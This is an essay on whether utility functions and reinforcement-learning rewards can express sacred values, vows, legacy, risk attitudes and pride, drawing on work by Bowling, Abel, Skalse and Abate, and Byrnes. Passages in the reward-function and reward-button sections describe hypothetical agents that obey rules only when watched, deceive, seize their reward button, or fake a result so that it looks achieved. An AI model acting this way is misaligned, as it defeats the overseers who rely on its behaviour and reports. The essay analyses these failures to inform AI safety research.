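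People who refuse to sell something they hold sacred may still accept a small risk of losing it. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people whether they would approve a genetically engineered wheat with various benefits and possible harms, including the extinction of wild species. Sometimes people said that a harm was unacceptable in any amount, but approved the wheat anyway if the harm was unlikely enough.

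A large but finite weight would produce this pattern. Let

U = 1,000,000 × s + m,

where s is 1 if the sacred thing survives and 0 if it does not, and m is any other benefit. Someone with this utility function would refuse to destroy the sacred thing for a benefit of 20, or even 900,000. But she would accept a benefit of 20 in return for a risk smaller than 20 in a million. The last column of the table gives the proportion of cases in which people approved the wheat when its benefit was certain, although they had called the harm unacceptable.

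| Chance of harm | Expected loss with a weight of one million | Accepts a benefit of 20? | Accepts under lexical priority? | Approved the wheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 | No | No | 7.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | No | No | 9.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | Yes | No | 28.2% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.1 | Yes | No | 43.0% |

Baron and Leshner point out that people may treat a very small probability as zero and so still think of the value as absolute. They would then be misjudging the risk of repeated decisions. Someone who takes a one-in-ten-million risk ten million times has about a 63 per cent chance of causing the harm at least once. In more than half of the cases, people who had called the harm unacceptable did not approve the wheat even at the lowest risk. They may have had lexical priorities or a weight much larger than one million, and no finite number of choices could rule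 out a larger weight.

A weight of one million on the sacred thing can reproduce lexical priority exactly if the options are limited. Suppose other benefits never differ by more than 100, and any two unequal risks to the sacred thing differ by at least 1 in 1,000. The safer option then gains at least 1,000 from its lower risk and loses at most 100 in other benefits, so it always scores higher. But an optimiser that can search beyond those limits may find a plan with a smaller difference in risk or a much larger benefit. If it found a benefit of 1,000,001, it would destroy the sacred thing to get it.

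### Reasons that a ranking leaves out

Lexical priority and the large weight both imply that if Miriam loses the land, she should prefer to get $1 billion for it rather than nothing. Ginges and colleagues found that adding money to a deal made people like her angrier. This doesn't quite refute either model, because they measured hostility. Miriam might resent the richer deal more but still choose it if she had to lose the land anyway. A modeller could also treat "gives up the land" and "sells the land" as different outcomes.

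Several writers have argued that such models fail, even when they describe the ranking well, because they leave out the reason for the refusal. In *Economy and Society* (1922), Max Weber contrasted instrumentally rational action with value-rational action, which people take because they believe it is valuable in itself, whatever its prospects of success. Ginges and Atran similarly describe people who act on "principles rather than prospects". For example, a settler might chain himself to his house even though he knows the army will remove him.

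A utility theorist can reply by giving a value to the resistance itself. If resisting is worth 20 to the settler, saving the house is worth 50 and being arrested costs him 10, then resisting has an expected utility of

20 + 50p − 10,

where p is the chance of saving the house. This is positive even when p is zero, so he resists. The reply works, but the value has to belong to his own resistance and not to resistance in general, or he might stay at home whenever that would inspire two other people to resist. Baron and Leshner found some evidence that people think in this way. Those with absolute values tended to be less willing to cause a small harm in order to prevent a larger one of the same kind, such as wiping out 2 species of fish to save 20.

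Sen's idea of commitment raises a different problem. In *Rational fools*, he distinguished it from sympathy. Someone who tries to stop torture because hearing about it makes her feel sick acts from sympathy. If hearing about it does not make her feel worse off, but she thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something about it, she has a commitment. She may then choose an act that she expects to leave her worse off than an alternative would. A utility theorist can accept this, because utility in the modern sense represents preference, not welfare. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, defines a preference as a comparison that takes into account everything a person considers relevant, including her commitments.

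But on this definition, a commitment and a craving are both preferences, and they can lead to different choices. A smoker offered a pill that removes his craving may well take it. Miriam would refuse a pill that removed her attachment to the land, even if it left her happier, because she thinks the land deserves her loyalty. The theorist can include her loyalty in the outcome, but nobody could have learned from her refusals of money that it belonged there.

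In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz called two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Incommensurability challenges completeness, whereas lexical priority ranks every pair of options and violates only continuity. A theorist can represent incommensurable options with several utility functions, counting one option as better only if all of them rank it higher. But incommensurability doesn't fit Miriam well, because she has no doubt that keeping the land is better than selling it.

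Raz also thought that refusing to compare some things with money is part of what it means to value them. A woman who takes a well-paid job abroad for a month may be furious with a man who offers her the same sum just to stay away from her husband. Tetlock and colleagues use this idea to explain why people condemned Robert for thinking about the money. Many economists would answer that people's choices put a price on sacred things whether they admit it or not. The theorist can add that the observer assigns the numbers, so the wife never has to make the comparison herself. That seems right as long as the observer only wants to predict what she will do, but if he asks her to name the price, he is making the offer that offended her.

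Elizabeth Anderson's expressive theory, in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), best fits what Ginges and colleagues found. She argues that we value people and things in different ways, such as by loving, respecting or using them, and that a rational act adequately expresses the appropriate attitude. Outcomes matter because of the people and things we care about. On this view, offering $1 billion for the land treats it as something to use and exchange, and offering more does so more blatantly. Making a symbolic concession can express respect even if it has no practical effect.

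The theorist can count what a deal expresses as part of its outcome, much as Nozick gave acts a symbolic utility. The calculation is then easy, but someone has to find out what each side would regard as respect, and a mediator could not learn this from a list of the sums each side had refused. Ginges and colleagues quote two interviews from June 2006. Ghazi Hamad, a spokesman for the Hamas-led government, said that talks about the right of return could start once Israel had apologised for 1948. Isaac Ben Israel, a retired Israeli general, said that Israel could make a deal once it felt that Hamas had recognised its right to exist as a Jewish state.

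## What a reward function can and cannot express

A utility function can score a whole peace deal at once, including an apology one side made years before the signing. An engineer training an artificial agent usually has to score its behaviour step by step. If she wants the agent to keep its word, or to leave something behind when it stops running, she must give each step a number that reflects that preference, and for some preferences no such numbers exist.

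### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's conjecture that maximising an expected sum of rewards can describe any goal dates from 2004, and researchers now call it the reward hypothesis. If an agent receives the rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the sum is usually

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With a γ of 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 now, 9 at the next step and 8.1 at the step after that. The agent looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that has the highest expected sum.

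The hypothesis is easy to defend if a reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. Bowling and colleagues point out that, for any utility function over histories, each step's reward can be the amount by which that step changes the utility. If the agent's history is worth 3 on Monday night and 7 on Tuesday night, Tuesday's reward is 4. The rewards then add up to the final utility. But calculating them requires the agent's complete history, and the number of possible histories grows very quickly. With ten possible steps at each moment, there are ten billion histories of ten steps.

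Engineers prefer Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step, because they let an agent work out how good a situation is from the situations that may follow it, regardless of how it got there. The serious dispute is whether Markov rewards are enough.

### Behaviour that no Markov reward singles out

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers a designer, Alice, who uses rewards to convey a task to a learning agent, Bob. The task might be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories. The paper proves that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can convey. One example is always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

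A variant of their smallest example shows why. Suppose Bob travels back and forth between a northern and a southern town, and in each he gives a speech for or against a war. Alice doesn't mind which side he takes as long as he takes the same side in both towns. Let N₊ and N₋ be the rewards for speaking for and against the war in the north, and S₊ and S₋ the rewards in the south. Over a round trip, Bob's four policies earn:

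| | For the war in the south | Against the war in the south |
|---|---|---|
| For the war in the north | N₊ + S₊ | N₊ + S₋ |
| Against the war in the north | N₋ + S₊ | N₋ + S₋ |

Alice wants both consistent policies, top left and bottom right, to score higher than both inconsistent ones. This is impossible because the two consistent scores have the same sum as the two inconsistent scores, N₊ + N₋ + S₊ + S₋. Discounting does not help, because it only multiplies the northern rewards by one fixed weight and the southern rewards by another. Whether a speech in the south is acceptable depends on what Bob says in the north, and a Markov reward for the southern speech cannot depend on that.

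Alice could avoid the problem by choosing a side for Bob and giving him a reward of 1 for each speech in favour of the war and −1 for each speech against it. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) that rewards like these can make any fixed rule of behaviour the best one. The method has a similar weakness to the function of ones and zeros that fits any person's life, because the designer must already know the right action in every situation.

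It also ranks the other policies badly. A Bob who always opposes the war scores −2 on each round trip, while a Bob who changes sides between towns scores 0, although Alice would much prefer the first. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) argues that the ranking of imperfect policies matters because learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complicated world.

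Abel and colleagues tested how common inexpressible tasks are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies, 200 sets at a time, in tiny worlds, mostly with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no Markov reward. The proportion that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less similar. They also found an efficient method that constructs a suitable reward or shows that none exists, but Alice can use it only if she knows exactly how Bob's world works. She could also give Bob several rewards at each step, as one might for somebody who puts land before money. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proved that this is enough for any set of fixed policies, apart from degenerate cases.

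### From preferences over histories to rewards

Bowling and colleagues started from preferences over histories, where each step is an observation and the action that follows it. If these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, some utility function u represents them. Bowling and colleagues added a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, which determines whether u breaks up into Markov rewards.

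Write t·A for a step t followed by a history A. In terms of utility, the fifth axiom requires every step t to have a number γ(t), from 0 to 1, such that for any histories A and B

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

Adding the same first step to two histories may therefore shrink the difference between them, but by a factor that does not depend on the histories.

Bowling and colleagues state the axiom with two gambles, because an axiom about preferences should not mention utilities. The first gamble gives t·A (t followed by A) with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) and otherwise B. The second gives t·B with the same probability and otherwise A. The agent must find the gambles equally good. Suppose t is a day of waiting, worth 1 in itself, with γ(t) = 0.5. If A is worth 10 and B is worth 4, then t·A is worth 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 and t·B is worth 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. The first gamble is worth ⅔ × 6 + ⅓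 × 4 = 16/3, and the second is worth ⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × 10, which is also 16/3. If γ(t) were 1, the axiom would require the agent not to care which of two equally likely histories began with the day of waiting.

The rewards follow quickly. Let B be the empty history, in which nothing happens, and set its utility to 0. Let r(t) be the utility of the step t on its own. The equation becomes

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

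for any history h. Applying it again to the rest of the history gives, for three steps,

r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃).

This is Sutton's sum, except that the discount may vary from step to step. A γ(t) of 0 means that nothing after t counts, as when a game ends. Bowling and colleagues also proved the converse, that any rewards of this form produce preferences that satisfy all five axioms. The hypothesis, as they read it, is therefore true of a goal if and only if the goal satisfies the axioms.

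Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had reached a similar result from an axiom that is easier to judge. The axiom, memorylessness, requires that an agent can ignore the past when it compares possible futures. If one future is better than another, it must still be better after any step that leads to the same situation. In their version, a step can multiply later utility by any positive number, so it can make everything after it matter more. Such a utility function could represent a woman's view that her conduct matters three times as much once she becomes a judge, but not a view that her appointment reverses which conduct is better.

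### A vow

Making a promise changes people's preferences in just this way. Suppose a pilgrim stops at a chapel, where he may vow to walk to a distant shrine. The road beyond it will hurt his knees, and he can either endure the pain or quit. Enduring costs him 10. If he has made no vow, quitting costs him nothing. If he has made one, quitting costs him 15, as abandoning his role did for the man who believed a prophecy about his own suffering. Let v be the step of making the vow, E enduring and Q quitting. Then

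u(E) = −10 and u(Q) = 0,

but

u(v·E) = −10 and u(v·Q) = −15.

Without the vow, he would rather quit, and after it he would rather endure. There is nothing irrational about these preferences by von Neumann and Morgenstern's standards, since the four histories have definite utilities and he can use them to rank any gambles. But the fifth axiom requires that

u(v·E) − u(v·Q) = γ(v) × [u(E) − u(Q)].

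The left side is −10 + 15 = 5. The right side is −10 × γ(v), which cannot be positive because γ(v) cannot be negative. So no Markov reward represents the pilgrim's preferences. The same holds whenever quitting is better without the vow and enduring is better after it, because the two sides then have opposite signs or the right side is zero.

A designer might try to fix this by attaching a large reward or penalty to the vow itself, but the pilgrim would receive it whether he endured or quit, so it would not affect his choice. A penalty of 15 for quitting would keep him on the road after a vow, but it would do the same to a man who had made no vow. Allowing γ(v) to be −0.5 would give the right answer about the road, since −10 × −0.5 = 5. But it would also reverse the sign of every later reward, so after his vow the pilgrim would prefer going hungry to eating.

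### Giving the agent a memory

The problem arises because quitting looks like the same step whether or not the pilgrim has made a vow. Both Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh and Bowling and colleagues suggest adding information about the past to what the reward depends on. Here, one fact is enough. If the agent observes at every step whether it has vowed, the designer can use these rewards, with no discount:

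| What the agent observes on the road | Endures | Quits |
|---|---|---|
| Has not vowed | −10 | 0 |
| Has vowed | −10 | −15 |

The agent now quits if it has not vowed and endures if it has. The designer has again re-described the outcomes, this time at a single step, by treating quitting and quitting after a vow as different steps.

But an agent with these rewards would never make a vow, because the best it can do is stay silent and quit, for a total of 0. To get it to vow and keep its word, the designer must set the reward for vowing above 10. If she sets it at 12, vowing and enduring earns 12 − 10 = 2. She then has to prevent the agent from repeating the vow to collect 12 each time. She also has to account for releases, which medieval pilgrims could request from the Church. If getting a release carries a reward of −3, the agent will vow, obtain the release and quit, for a total of 9. A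 person who cared about keeping his word might accept a release that he requested because he was ill, but be ashamed of one that he had planned from the start.

Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues developed a general method for giving rewards a memory, which they call a reward machine. It consists of a list of conditions, rules for which events lead from one condition to another, and a separate set of rewards for each condition. A simple machine for the vow has four conditions:

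| Condition | Event | Next condition | Reward for the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Makes the vow | Bound | 12 |
| Bound | Reaches the shrine | Fulfilled | 0 |
| Bound | Quits | Broken | −15 |

The walk still has a reward of −10 in every condition. Since no event leads back to "free", the agent cannot receive the reward of 12 twice. The designer could add further rules for a pilgrim who has broken his vow, such as a reward for making amends. As long as the agent observes the current condition as well as its surroundings, the reward again depends only on the latest step. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend reward machines for representing preferences that extend over time, and also temporal logics, which are formal languages for rules such as "never quit after making a vow".

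Memory makes learning slower. If the pilgrim's world has 1,000 situations and the machine has four conditions, the agent has up to 4,000 combinations to learn about. Keeping track of twenty promises, each either in force or not, takes more than a million conditions. A reward machine has a fixed number of conditions, so it cannot count without limit. A man who feels bound to return every favour he receives would eventually owe more favours than any given machine could record.

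The designer also needs a way to detect the events. Detecting that the pilgrim has reached the shrine is easy, but deciding whether he has kept his vow is harder if he rode most of the way in a cart. People who share his religion could discuss this when it happened. If the designer leaves the question open until then, the agent may already have taken the cart, because riding hurts less than walking and the machine still records that the agent reached the shrine.

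### Rewards after an agent's end

Memory cannot help an agent care about what happens after it stops running. Suppose an agent builds a library, and its designer switches the agent off the next day. The library might stand for three hundred years, or somebody might knock it down within a week. Bowling and colleagues call an agent's goals subjective when the agent can compute the reward from its own observations. The agent's history h is the same in both futures, so no choice of such rewards can give them different utilities u(h). The woman who donated a library faced the same difficulty if her utility depended only on her own experiences.

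Bowling and colleagues treat objective goals as a separate case, in which the preferences belong to a designer with her own observations. She may see things that the agent does not, and the definition allows her to keep watching after the agent stops running. If her preferences over her own histories satisfy the five axioms, there are rewards whose expected sum ranks the agent's policies as she does.

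Suppose a standing library is worth 100 to the agent's designer. A stone building has a 0.9 chance of lasting and takes the agent extra effort worth 5. A brick building has a 0.5 chance of lasting and takes no extra effort. If we count only what happens while the agent is running, stone is worth −5 and brick 0, so the agent should use brick. If we also count what the designer will see later, stone is worth 90 − 5 = 85 and brick 50, so the agent should use stone.

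She must also choose the discount factor, γ, carefully. At 0.99 per year, a reward three hundred years away keeps about 5 per cent of its value. At 0.99 per day, which might seem harmless for a week-long task, it keeps almost none. Bowling and colleagues let γ vary from step to step, so she could set it to 1 for the years in which the library only has to stand.

These rewards rank the agent's policies correctly, but nobody can deliver them to an agent that no longer exists. The designer could instead reward the agent on its last day according to how long she expects the library to last. Like the donor's hypnotist, the agent could then produce the belief without making it true. If she could not tell the difference, it would get as much reward for making a brick library look like stone as for building with stone.

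She could also train a series of agents in a simulation that runs for centuries after each agent stops, adjusting each new agent according to how the previous one's library fared. The result would be only as good as the simulation's model of weather, wars and university budgets. Or she could build an agent that plans by predicting the consequences of its actions and choosing those with the highest expected sum of rewards, including rewards it will never receive. Such an agent could be said to care about its legacy as the donor does. But Sutton's hypothesis is about maximising a signal the agent receives, whereas this agent would be using the sum as a utility function over the future of the world.

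### Caution and keeping a way out

A person may be more willing to gamble when she is already wealthy. Economists represent this by applying a function such as the square root or the logarithm to her total wealth. Skalse and Abate asked whether a Markov reward could represent the same attitude to risk when it concerns an agent's total reward.

Suppose an agent values a total of x at √x and must choose between 4 for certain and an even chance of 10 or nothing. If it has earned nothing so far, the certain 4 is worth √4 = 2 and the gamble is worth ½ × √10, or about 1.58, so it should take the 4. If it has already earned 100, the certain 4 is worth √104, or about 10.20, and the gamble is worth ½ × √110 + ½ × √100, or about 10.24, so it should gamble. The right choice depends on past earnings, which a Markov reward leaves out.

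Skalse and Abate proved a more general result for discount factors of at least 0.5, which covers nearly all practical work. If two Markov reward functions rank every possible sequence of steps in the same order, their totals can differ only in their zero and their unit, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. So no Markov reward has totals that are the square roots or logarithms of another's. A designer can sometimes get around this limit in an environment where few sequences are possible, but the same rewards may fail in other environments. As with the vow, she can also let the agent observe the missing fact, which here is its earnings so far.

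Other goals concern what an agent could do, even if it never does it. Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks, and give the example of requiring that an agent always be able to return to where it started. Similarly, a founder might accept a buyer's terms only if she remains free to walk out, though she has no plan to leave. A designer who knows a building well can list the rooms that have no way back and penalize the agent for entering them. In another building, a door that looks the same may lock behind the agent, and the list will be wrong. Skalse and Abate proved that any modal task can be expressed as an ordinary reward in each particular environment, but that no single reward works in all environments unless the task only appears to depend on what is possible.

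Pride can create a similar problem. Responders in the ultimatum game refused an offer of 2 out of 10 more often when the proposer could have split the money equally than when he had no choice. A designer who knew the rules could penalize accepting 2, but that penalty would be wrong under different rules, even if the agent saw the same offer. The agent would need to observe or infer what else the proposer could have offered.

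Researchers have built special algorithms for some goals that Markov rewards cannot express, including lexical priorities, risk aversion and avoiding side effects. Skalse and Abate cite several of these algorithms as evidence that reinforcement learning can be used to pursue such goals.

### What a reward means

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) accept that the reward hypothesis has been very productive, but warn that writing down a Markov reward forces the goal to fit all five axioms, and they doubt that every goal can. The philosopher Ruth Chang, whom they cite, argues that a stick cannot simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length. If happiness and justice are like this, there may be no answer to which matters more, in which case the completeness axiom fails.

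Suppose a founder cannot say whether she would rather have her name on a hospital or spend the next year's evenings with her children. A designer building an agent to act for her might try to stay neutral by giving each option a reward of 50. If the hospital then comes with a free newspaper photograph worth 1, the agent will choose it by 51 to 50, though the founder would probably be as undecided as before. Following the numbers is reasonable for an agent that must act at once, but this one could ask the founder, and two equal rewards give it no reason to.

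*Three Dogmas* also mentions caution about risk as a challenge to independence, because of the choices that Allais described. By contrast, an agent that maximises the expected square root of its total satisfies independence and violates only the fifth axiom, so rewards can express its preferences once it remembers its earnings. A person who makes Allais's choices has no utility function over sums of money, and remembering her past earnings would not give her one. Bowling and colleagues could answer that people often choose badly and that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. This defence is fair if Allais's choices are mistakes, but not if people want to avoid the regret they expect to feel.

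*Three Dogmas* recommends staying open to other languages for goals. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, take the comparison with language further by treating rewards as a notation that needs an interpretation. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, just as a single word makes no claim. Once a designer has decided how rewards add up over time and chance, the rewards express a preference among ways of behaving. Multiplying every reward by ten changes the numbers but not the preference, so the meaning stays the same.

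Small changes in notation can accidentally alter the meaning, though. In one of Abel and Ho's examples, a woman training for a marathon rewards herself whenever she runs faster than the day before. If there is no penalty for running slower, her best plan is to alternate slow and fast days, collecting a reward every other day. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 how to avoid this. In the simplest case, with no discount, she should lose exactly as much for slowing down as she gained for speeding up, so that returning to her original speed leaves her with no net reward.

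Abel and Ho's account implies that a reward function does not represent the reason for a preference. Suppose one pilgrim keeps his vow because breaking it would be dishonourable, and another because his neighbours would despise him. If everyone in their village makes vows in public, the same penalty of 15 for quitting represents both men's preferences. A designer could build two different reward machines, one that enters the "bound" condition when a pilgrim makes a vow and another that enters it when the neighbours hear of the vow. The machines would give identical rewards in the village, so training there would not distinguish the agents that used them. If each agent then made a vow alone on the road, the first would walk on to the shrine and the second would go home.

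## A proposal to build pride into a reward function

A designer can write a rule for keeping a vow that nobody else has heard, but she would need another rule for every other kind of conduct she wants from an agent. Human pride is more general, so a woman raised among people who admired honesty can be proud of telling the truth in a situation none of them foresaw. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Steven Byrnes (2025) proposes a mechanism for this kind of pride and asks whether future artificial agents will have anything like it.

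Byrnes, a physicist by training, studies the brain's algorithms and the safety of artificial intelligence. He thinks the brain learns by reinforcement and has a built-in reward function, in which dozens of things count as good or bad. Pain is bad, for example, and eating when hungry is good. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, his theory divides the brain into a system that learns from experience and a mostly hardwired system that supplies the goals and rewards that shape the learning. Approval reward, his name for the main source of pride, belongs to the hardwired system.

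### From a pleased friend to an imagined one

Approval reward is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. If Zoe is watching a man, he feels good when she seems pleased and bad when she seems unhappy, so he comes to want her to like him and what he is doing. Byrnes thinks the effect is largest with friends and people we admire, which would explain why thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds.

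The reward then spreads to similar situations, including ones where Zoe is absent and the man only imagines what she would think. The imagined approval is fainter than real approval, but he can have it whenever he likes. Byrnes suspects that this happens thousands of times a day. Imagined approval lets a person take pride in keeping a norm when nobody is watching, as some students may have done when they left an insulting 2 yuan in its envelope. Byrnes also uses it to explain why people seek credit, avoid blame and punish those who break norms.

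The man does not have to expect Zoe to ever find out. He feels the pleasure as soon as he has the thought, so his audience could just as well be a dead grandfather or a cartoon character.

### The reward button

Suppose an engineer secretly watches a robot and presses a button to reward it whenever she sees it follow a rule. Byrnes expects the robot to want people to notice it following rules, rather than to become proud of following them. He also expects it to be ruthless and deceptive underneath. If the robot can see the button, he thinks it will want someone to press it and will eventually seize the button itself.

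Suppose breaking the rule is worth 3 to the robot and a press of the button is worth 5. When the engineer is watching, the robot gets 5 for obeying and 3 for disobeying, so it obeys. When she isn't, it disobeys, because obeying earns nothing and disobeying still earns 3. A hidden camera helps only while the robot can't tell whether she is watching. If the robot assigns probability w to being watched, its expected reward for obeying is 5w, so it obeys when w is above 0.6.

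If we remove the button and give the robot a penalty of 4 whenever it thinks of itself as breaking the rule, disobeying is worth 3 − 4 = −1 and obeying is worth 0, whether or not anyone is watching.

A defender of the button could say a robot might accidentally learn a sincere wish to follow rules, since following them and being seen to follow them usually go together in training. Byrnes thinks the robot would either never learn this wish or quickly unlearn it. His argument is persuasive if training continues after the robot discovers that it can break rules unseen, because each unseen violation then brings it more reward. It is weaker if training stops before that discovery.

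### Rewards that respond to thoughts

Nearly all the reward functions in the research literature are what Byrnes calls "behaviorist", meaning they respond to what an agent does, not what it thinks. A reward function for pride must respond to thoughts as well. Two men sitting quietly in a room behave identically even if one is planning a kindness and the other a fraud, but only the first has reason to be proud.

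People can also be proud or ashamed of their desires, as when a man wants sweets but wishes he didn't. Byrnes lists three ways a desire could turn out well or badly for him: it may lead him to act, other people may detect it, or his reward function may respond to it directly. If only the first mattered, wanting sweets would be good whenever getting sweets was good, and the man would have no reason to wish his craving away. Approval reward works mainly in the third way. Because his reward function has access to his thoughts, it can reward the desires that his friends and idols would admire if they could read his mind.

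In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), Byrnes uses this idea to explain why someone who craves approval might not cheat to get it. (IDA is an earlier proposal for training AI systems, which he rejects.) His example is Alex, who greatly admires Hugh, a lover of honesty. Suppose Alex could raise Hugh's opinion of him by 9 with a lie, or by 6 with honest work. If he cared only about Hugh's later opinion, he would lie. But when Alex considers lying, he imagines Hugh being appalled by the plan itself. If that thought subtracts 8 and the thought of honest work adds 2, the lie is worth 9 − 8 = 1 and honest work is worth 6 + 2 = 8. Byrnes does not claim that honesty always wins, since Alex would still be tempted by a lie that raised Hugh's opinion by 20.

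An artificial version would face two difficulties, which Byrnes takes from a 2018 essay by Abram Demski. No human supervisor could inspect the billions of plans an agent might consider, so the agent would need a learned substitute for the supervisor, which could differ from the original. The substitute might also not understand the plans, just as a supervisor who knows nothing about nanotechnology cannot tell a good nanotechnology proposal from a bad one. Pride may need less expertise, since Hugh can disapprove of faking an experiment without understanding the physics, though he would have to know enough to recognise the fake.

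### Long plans and immediate pride

Standard reinforcement learning does not easily explain why an eighteen-year-old who plans to become a doctor in fifteen years signs up for a chemistry class. A reward fifteen years away would keep half its value only if the discount factor were about 0.99987 per day. She also cannot have learned the value of being a doctor from past rewards, because she has never been one.

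Byrnes concludes that something must be motivating the student now, and that it is almost always approval reward. She is proud of taking the class because she imagines what people she admires would think of it. He explains saving for a car the same way. If a man saving for three months loses 2 units of reward by skipping a night out but gains 3 by telling his friends about his plan, or imagining telling them, he is already better off on the day he saves. Neither the student nor the saver needs a reward function that gives much weight to the distant future.

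Byrnes cites as evidence how people react to "earning to give", the practice of taking a well-paid job to donate the money. Many assume that the donor really wants the perks and status. He thinks they expect the first step of any long plan to bring approval, and suspect a hidden motive when it doesn't seem to. He adds that earning to give became more common once there was a community that admired it. But a community also spreads arguments and practical advice, which could have had the same effect.

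One reader objected that a concept that covers saving for a car could cover almost anything, and asked what it predicted that other explanations did not. The objection is reasonable, because supporters of any theory of motivation can say that something moves the saver now. He might just enjoy imagining himself driving the car. In reply to another reader, Byrnes describes somebody who enjoys a meal and returns to the restaurant a month later, despite holiday bus times and a blocked pavement. Good food seems to be enough to motivate that plan. Byrnes also mentions a former boss he considers a sociopath, who became head of research at a major American university. Since Byrnes believes that sociopaths have little or no approval reward, he cannot think that every long career depends on it.

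Byrnes's claim is therefore about how most people usually carry out long plans, and researchers could test it. They could ask people who are saving for a purchase whom they admire and what those people would think of it, then check who is still saving three months later. If he is right, savers who expect their heroes to disapprove should give up sooner than savers who want their purchase just as much but expect approval.

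### A founder's imagined audience

Beth wants her name over her company's door in a hundred years, but she can also be rewarded now. She feels proud when she imagines a stranger reading the name with admiration long after her death. An agent with a similar reward could build a lasting library without needing any reward after its designer switches it off.

Pride could cause Beth to want a real company with her name on it without pride itself being what she wants. If pride were all she wanted, she should accept the hypnotist's offer to convince her that her name would last. Byrnes's account suggests that she would refuse. She has to consider the offer before she can accept it, and the stranger she imagines admires a woman who built a company, not one who paid to believe that she had. This also answers the sceptic who said that the library donor was only buying pleasant beliefs. The donor is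 still choosing the library, even if she does so because the thought of it pleases her more than the thought of the hypnotist.

Beth might want to be remembered even if she felt no pride. To find out, an observer could look at whether she takes steps that would help her name last but that nobody she admires would praise. Suppose the company will survive only if she quietly pays to settle an embarrassing lawsuit. Once her advisers convince her of this, she should settle promptly if her wish is independent of pride, but keep putting it off if she needs pride to motivate each step. Byrnes could reply that she is proud of doing whatever the company needs. To test that reply, the observer would have to ask her beforehand what she would be proud of, as with the widow's climb.

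Byrnes also argues that approval reward gives people little reason to protect their present goals. If everyone Beth admired came to think monuments were vulgar, she might stop wanting one and feel that she had grown up. An agent that cared only about her name surviving would want to prevent that change, since a Beth who had lost interest might sell the name. Byrnes acknowledges that approval reward can also create a wish to impress real people in the future, which gives a person reason to keep that goal.

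### Whether a utility maximiser can be proud

Byrnes makes a stronger claim about utility maximisers. As far as he can tell, "under common assumptions" approval reward cannot fit into a utility-maximising framework and still have the effects it has in people. His argument relies on the assumptions that utility depends on things in the outside world, such as a cure for cancer, and that a desire matters only because of what the agent does about it. Wanting a cure is then good only because a cure is good, and the agent has no separate reason to be proud of wanting one.

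The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require neither assumption, since a modeller can re-describe outcomes to include thoughts. A utility function can easily represent Alex's choice by assigning 1 to "lies, and thinks of himself as a liar" and 8 to "works honestly, and is proud of it". So if Byrnes's claim is about which choices a utility function can represent, it does not hold for utility over one's own thoughts.

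An agent built to maximise such a function might not behave like Alex. Suppose Alex could move in with a group of cynics who admire a successful fraud. The idea disgusts him, which takes 8 units off his total today. But he knows that he would eventually adopt their standards, and that they are easy to impress, so he would then feel 3 units of pride a week instead of the 2 he gets from being honest. An agent that adds up its proud thoughts should move if it expects to live with the cynics, and share their standards, for more than eight weeks. Alex stays, because the Hugh he imagines today is judging the whole plan and does not care how proud Alex would feel later as a fraudster.

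A modeller could represent this by ranking plans only by Alex's present reaction to them. But Alex's reactions will change as he meets people he admires, and he may welcome the change, so the modeller would need a new ranking each time. A utility function over his whole life could still fit everything he did, as the function of ones and zeros does, but he would not be planning ahead to protect the outcomes that score highly on it. If Byrnes means by a utility maximiser someone who does plan ahead in this way, his claim is right.

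An agent that tried to maximise its total future reward would also join the cynics, even if approval reward were one of its rewards. Byrnes's proposal therefore needs an agent whose rewards shape its desires, and which chooses plans according to its present desires. He believes people are roughly like this, though they may also be able to exploit their own pride. One reader reported replacing the person whose approval they imagined with a fictional one, and then feeling proud of selfish acts and hardly moved by the deaths of loved ones.

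### Gaps in the mechanism

Approval reward better explains why people keep punishing those who break norms than how they start. Another reader pointed out that if nobody has ever seen a liar punished, no one has reason to think that punishing one would impress anybody.

Byrnes answered that enforcement could begin with ordinary anger. If two sisters want different dinners and their parents can provide only one, each may get angry with the other for threatening to spoil her evening, without wanting anyone's approval. People who see enough quarrels like this learn that anger shows what someone dislikes. A boy whose hero values honesty can then show that he values it too by getting angry with a liar. The reader found this plausible but wanted to know how the brain comes to treat someone as an enemy, which Byrnes had not worked out in detail. If he is right, approval reward has to be combined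 with anger to explain how enforcement begins. An agent without anger might follow norms but enforce them only if it had watched people do so.

The biology is also uncertain. Byrnes attributes approval reward to small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, but these groups are hypothetical, so engineers have no circuit to copy. They would have to build an agent that represented human feelings in a form its reward function could detect, and he says nobody knows how to do this. Even a faithful copy might work differently in a machine that did not grow up in a human body, at human speed and in human society.

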